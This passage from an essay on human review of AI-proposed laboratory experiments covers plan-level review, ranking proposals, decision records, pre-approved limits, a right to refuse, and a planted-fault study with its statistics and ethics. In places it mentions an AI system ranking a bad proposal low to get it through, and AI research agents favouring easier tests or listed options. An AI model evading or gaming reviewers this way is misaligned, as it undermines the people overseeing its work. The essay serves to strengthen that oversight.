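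The main advantage of reviewing whole plans instead of single steps is that people are more likely to do it. Reading one plan for a dozen experiments might take two hours, while reading twelve protocols at 45 minutes each would take nine. People also seem to engage more with plans, since Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of them but only 3 per cent of commands. A reviewer who sees all twelve experiments together can ask where they lead, which is impossible to tell from a single protocol.

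However, a plan does not show mistakes in the details. GPT-5's error in converting nanolitres to microlitres affected one plate, and a summary of the whole series would not have revealed it. A laboratory that reviews plans still needs software or a technician to check units, volumes and stock concentrations. It also has to decide how far the AI can depart from a plan before someone reviews the plan again.

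Reviewers also need to know how the AI arrived at its plan, because some faults show up only in the logs and code. When Luo and colleagues had Agent Laboratory choose datasets for a test in 1,000 runs, more than 80 per cent of its choices came from the first four on the list it received, regardless of difficulty. Another system, The AI Scientist v2, favoured easier tests once it could see the best published scores. Each choice might look reasonable in a finished protocol, but a reviewer who saw the full list of options in order would have a chance of spotting the pattern.

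Full logs are too long for most people to read, so it is probably more useful to give them a short list of the options the system considered, its reasons for dropping any, and the searches it ran. In a study that O'Brien and colleagues cite, 22 professional analysts checking AI-written analyses began by asking what the program had done. When something looked wrong, they turned to whether the results made sense. An executor has no results to look at before an experiment, and so depends even more on the record of the procedure.

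### Choosing what to read

A group that receives more proposals than it can read should read the ones most likely to matter. Suppose again that 100 proposals arrive in a week, the group can read 13, and readers notice 30 per cent of faults and act on all of them. If the group picks the 13 at random, it catches about 4 per cent of faults. If a ranking puts 60 per cent of the faulty proposals among those 13, it catches 18 per cent. Ranking gets more of the faulty proposals read, but it doesn't help readers notice faults or act on them.

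Ranking proposals for review helps only if the ranking is good. Pal and Mueller suggest that people give borderline papers more attention than the rest of an AI system's output, but they didn't test whether reviewers find more errors that way. Ranking by how much harm a fault could do may be easier than ranking by how likely a fault is. The NIH draft does this, with federal approval for the most dangerous or uncertain work, full committee review for work in the middle of the range, and delegated review for much of the rest. The system that writes the proposals should not rank them, because a system trying to get a bad proposal through could give it a low rank.

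A laboratory also has to check some of the proposals that the ranking excludes. Researchers who use AI to screen papers for literature reviews already do something similar. In *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a language model sorted 687 records and proposed excluding 663. Two reviewers examined the other 24 in full. A second screening of 66 randomly selected exclusions then reached the same decision as the model every time.

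The sample was too small to show that the model had missed few relevant papers. If the model had wrongly excluded 27 of the 663 papers, a random sample of 66 would still have contained none of them about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 per cent level, the result is therefore compatible with the model having missed as many relevant papers as it put forward. Errors on that scale are unlikely, but the audit alone cannot rule them out.

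*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of AI for wildlife cameras, usefully set an error threshold before its audit. Its single reviewer checked every paper that the AI marked for inclusion or was unsure about, and audited a sample of 16 exclusions and 25 inclusions. Three or more errors would have meant rescreening every paper, but the audit found none. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents the reviewer from explaining errors away, but this threshold was lenient. If one exclusion in ten had been wrong, a sample of 16 would have contained three or more errors only about a fifth of the time.

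### A record of decisions

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it influenced. Trattner recommends keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. *Disclosure is not documentation* makes a similar distinction and lists items for a fuller record, including the task, the tool, the type of prompt, what people did with the output and how they verified it.

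A record of decisions does little by itself to help people notice problems. But having to write a reason for accepting a proposal may get them to read at least part of it. A record also lets a colleague check the decisions later, and it is probably the easiest way to find drift, because a year of entries shows changes of direction that a single entry doesn't.

Some research groups already keep such records. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes TRACE, a system used by five research projects at the University of California, Berkeley. For each decision, it stores whether a person or the AI proposed it, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether the team accepted, revised or rejected it. People and the AI proposed decisions about equally often, and people corrected or overrode the AI's work in a little over 12 per cent of cases. Like an approval rate, that figure is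 hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work needed correcting.

*Data Analysis Decision Records* (DADR) describes a file format in which people write down the choices behind an analysis, or have a language model extract them from existing code, and then accept or reject each one. Software can later check whether the code still follows the accepted decisions. This would help catch an AI that changed which patients an analysis left out, but it would not catch a bad rule for leaving patients out that people had already accepted.

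The burden depends on how much people have to record. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* argues that even modest use of a language model in a writing project can produce hundreds of prompts, and that sorting and editing them for publication could take many hours. Some otherwise honest researchers might then not mention that they had used AI at all. This is a strong objection to publishing every prompt, but a much weaker one to writing a few lines about each important decision when it is made. The greater danger with short records is that people fill them in without thinking. Asking executors to write down what they expected before reading the proposal takes more thought than having them tick a box marked "Checked?"

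### Limits that people set in advance

People can also review a set of limits once, carefully, and let software enforce them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built an AI agent that chooses which samples a chemical instrument should measure next. Before it starts, an expert must approve limits that include the goal, the measuring method, the samples it may use and the number of measurements, and must switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent doesn't need approval for each measurement, but software checks every request against the limits.

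Liu and colleagues tried this on a search for the best way to make a dye. The AI agent proposed testing six oxidants, chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the 28 samples. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results without a message from a researcher. Its ranking of the oxidants matched a separate analysis, and three chemists agreed with its identification of the product.

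During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12. It refused one because the researcher had not yet given permission to act. The others involved duplicate requests, a full queue or a clash with another user of the instrument. The software checks every request and always acts on a broken rule, so for faults that break a rule, the formula's probabilities of looking and acting are both 1. It detects no other faults. Liu and colleagues say their checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety assessment before people approve the limits.

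AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments, raises the same problem. People there prepared reagents, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) argues that running such a laboratory safely is not the same as preventing dangerous biology. For example, a rule against overfilling a well applies equally to harmless DNA and DNA that encodes a toxin. Turner also cites a synthetic biologist who questions whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

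Limits work only if people also respect them. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher in the dye project asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, without the approval step. Nothing went wrong, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but in a more dangerous experiment such a change would have called for a second review. Liu and colleagues also did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

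The choice of limit affects how the agent behaves. In simulations that replayed the same data, the agent typically found the best sample at about its seventh injection with a tight budget. With enough injections to measure all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection. Liu and colleagues ran the largest budget only once, but the result suggests that generous limits can make an agent less selective.

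GovAI also proposes that automated laboratories define conditions under which an experiment must stop until somebody reviews it. This would suit experiments that drift gradually. Labs could, for example, require a pause after every third change to a microbe, or whenever it grows faster than the original strain. Whoever sets the conditions has to anticipate the danger, so this moves expert review to an earlier stage. That makes sense if the expert has three uninterrupted hours to set the conditions and the person at the bench would have had six minutes to review the experiment.

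### A real right to refuse

Noticing a fault doesn't help if the executor runs the experiment anyway. A technician may do so because they think the scientist in charge knows better, a student because they don't want to seem ignorant, and a contractor because they lose money on every delayed job. American safety law protects employees who refuse a task mainly when they reasonably fear death or serious injury and there is no time to call an inspector. It doesn't protect a technician who refuses because they suspect that a drug's target is inactive in the chosen cells.

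A useful right to refuse would be broader and less drastic, letting the executor pause any proposal without proving it faulty. A named person would have to respond before work began, and the contract would cover the cost of the pause. Similarly, the NIH draft lets a biosafety committee member who reviews a case alone refer it to the full committee. These measures make it easier to act on a concern, but they would be of little use in a laboratory where nobody reads the plans.

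Resolving mistaken objections would probably take little time. In the earlier illustration, an experienced scientist who received 200 proposals a year objected to 35 sound ones. If each objection took 15 minutes to resolve, the total would be less than nine hours a year. The losses would be greater if cells died or an instrument stood idle in the meantime, so executors should read the plan before they thaw the cells.

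The gains from these remedies multiply if they work on different steps. Suppose ranking raises the chance of looking at a faulty proposal from 50 to 90 per cent, written judgements and better files raise the chance of noticing the fault from 30 to 45 per cent, and a right to refuse raises the chance of acting on it from 80 to 90 per cent. The catch rate would rise from 12 to about 36 per cent. These improvements are guesses, and even if they are right, nearly two-thirds of faulty proposals would still get through.

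### A study that would answer the question

A direct test would give working scientists AI proposals as part of their ordinary work, with safe faults planted in a few of them. One group would carry out the proposals. A second group with similar experience would read the same proposals and only approve them or object. The researchers would compare how often each group caught the faults.

The nearest existing design seems to be a randomised study that Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have preregistered but not yet reported, described in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*. It will test whether AI feedback that reflects how reliable it is helps 50 students, from senior undergraduates to doctoral candidates, to find major problems without raising more false concerns or being led into errors. Because the study concerns AI that helps people to review,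 it would not show whether people who carry out a plan examine it more closely than people who only read it.

The study could keep the workload normal by giving each participant two proposals a week for ten weeks, with a fault in one of the 20, chosen at random. Faults would then be rare enough that people would not expect one in every proposal. The random timing would also show whether faults get through more often in the tenth week than in the first.

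The faults could copy ones that AI systems and programmers produce. A search string could lack a drug's older name, an analysis could count some patients twice, or a protocol could leave out a control or dilute a harmless dye too much to see. Some should be slips and others errors of reasoning, and the researchers should predict which participants will miss which faults. A few should be outside the participant's speciality and come with a convincing false reason, as a deliberate fault might.

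The researchers would have to record when each fault was found, and only faults that people stop before the work begins would count towards the catch rate. If executors catch more faults than readers before the work begins, knowing that they will have to do the work makes people read more carefully. If executors catch more only once the experiment is running, execution protects against false results but much less against danger.

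A lab that tests executors with faulty proposals would also want to know whether they failed to look at the plan, notice the fault or act on it. Software could log whether they opened the plan, a notes field could record their doubts, and a short interview at the end could pick up doubts they had kept to themselves. Suppose that out of 30 faulty proposals, executors looked properly at 20 (67 per cent), noticed the fault in 11 of those 20 (55 per cent) and stopped 9 of those 11 (82 per cent). Noticing would be the weakest step, so the next hour of training would be best used on that.

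Nine out of 30 is a catch rate of 30 per cent, but with so few faults the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula, a standard way of putting an interval around a proportion, gives the limits as

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of faults and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 17 to 48 per cent. A laboratory could not tell from this whether its executors catch one fault in six or nearly half.

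| Planted faults | Faults caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 90 | 25% to 35% |

Comparing two groups requires even more faults. If readers caught 9 of 30 and executors 15 of 30, the difference would be 20 points, but its 95 per cent interval would run from about −4 to 44 points, so the difference could be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true catch rates of 30 and 50 per cent, the study would need about 93 faults in each group. At one fault per person, that means 186 scientists and 3,720 proposals. If the true rates were 30 and 40 per cent, it would need about 356 faults in each group.

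Several institutions together could run a study of 186 scientists, but one laboratory could not. Giving each person several faults would reduce the number of people needed, but a careless reader will tend to miss all of them, so three faults in one person's proposals provide less information than one fault in each of three people's. Raising the share of faulty proposals would also save effort, but it would make participants more suspicious than usual. A single laboratory could still run the 30-fault version, which is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 5 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

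### The ethics of planting faults

Planting faults deceives colleagues and wastes some of their time. A missed fault in a 16-hour experiment wastes two days of somebody's work, perhaps a student's. The researchers can limit the lost time by choosing faults that spoil an early step and having a coordinator, who knows where the faults are, stop the work soon after the executor begins. Similarly, in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the dangerous commands did not run even when testers approved them.

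Dangerous faults are the ones people most need to catch, but they are harder to study because planting them could hurt someone. Readers could safely receive a plan with a hazardous step as long as no one could carry it out. Executors could receive one only if the coordinator stopped them before they handled any materials. The study would therefore measure mostly harmless faults, and its results may not apply to dangerous ones, since people may be more alert to a step that could hurt them than to a missing control. The study should exclude experiments on patients or animals.

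Participants should consent beforehand, and an ethics committee should approve the study. Telling people that some proposals will contain faults probably makes them more careful, which would tend to inflate the measured catch rate. A reasonable compromise is to obtain consent weeks in advance, tell participants that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, and keep the faults rare. Supervisors should not learn how any individual did, so that a student who missed a planted fault does not have to explain it at a job interview.

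The researchers also need a sealed list of every planted fault, so that they can remove the affected data before anyone publishes or builds on them. A detailed account of which faults got past which kinds of scientist would help laboratories train their staff, but it would also help any person or AI system trying to get a bad proposal approved. The researchers should therefore publish catch rates only for broad types of fault and share the full list only with people who run such tests, which would keep most of the benefit.
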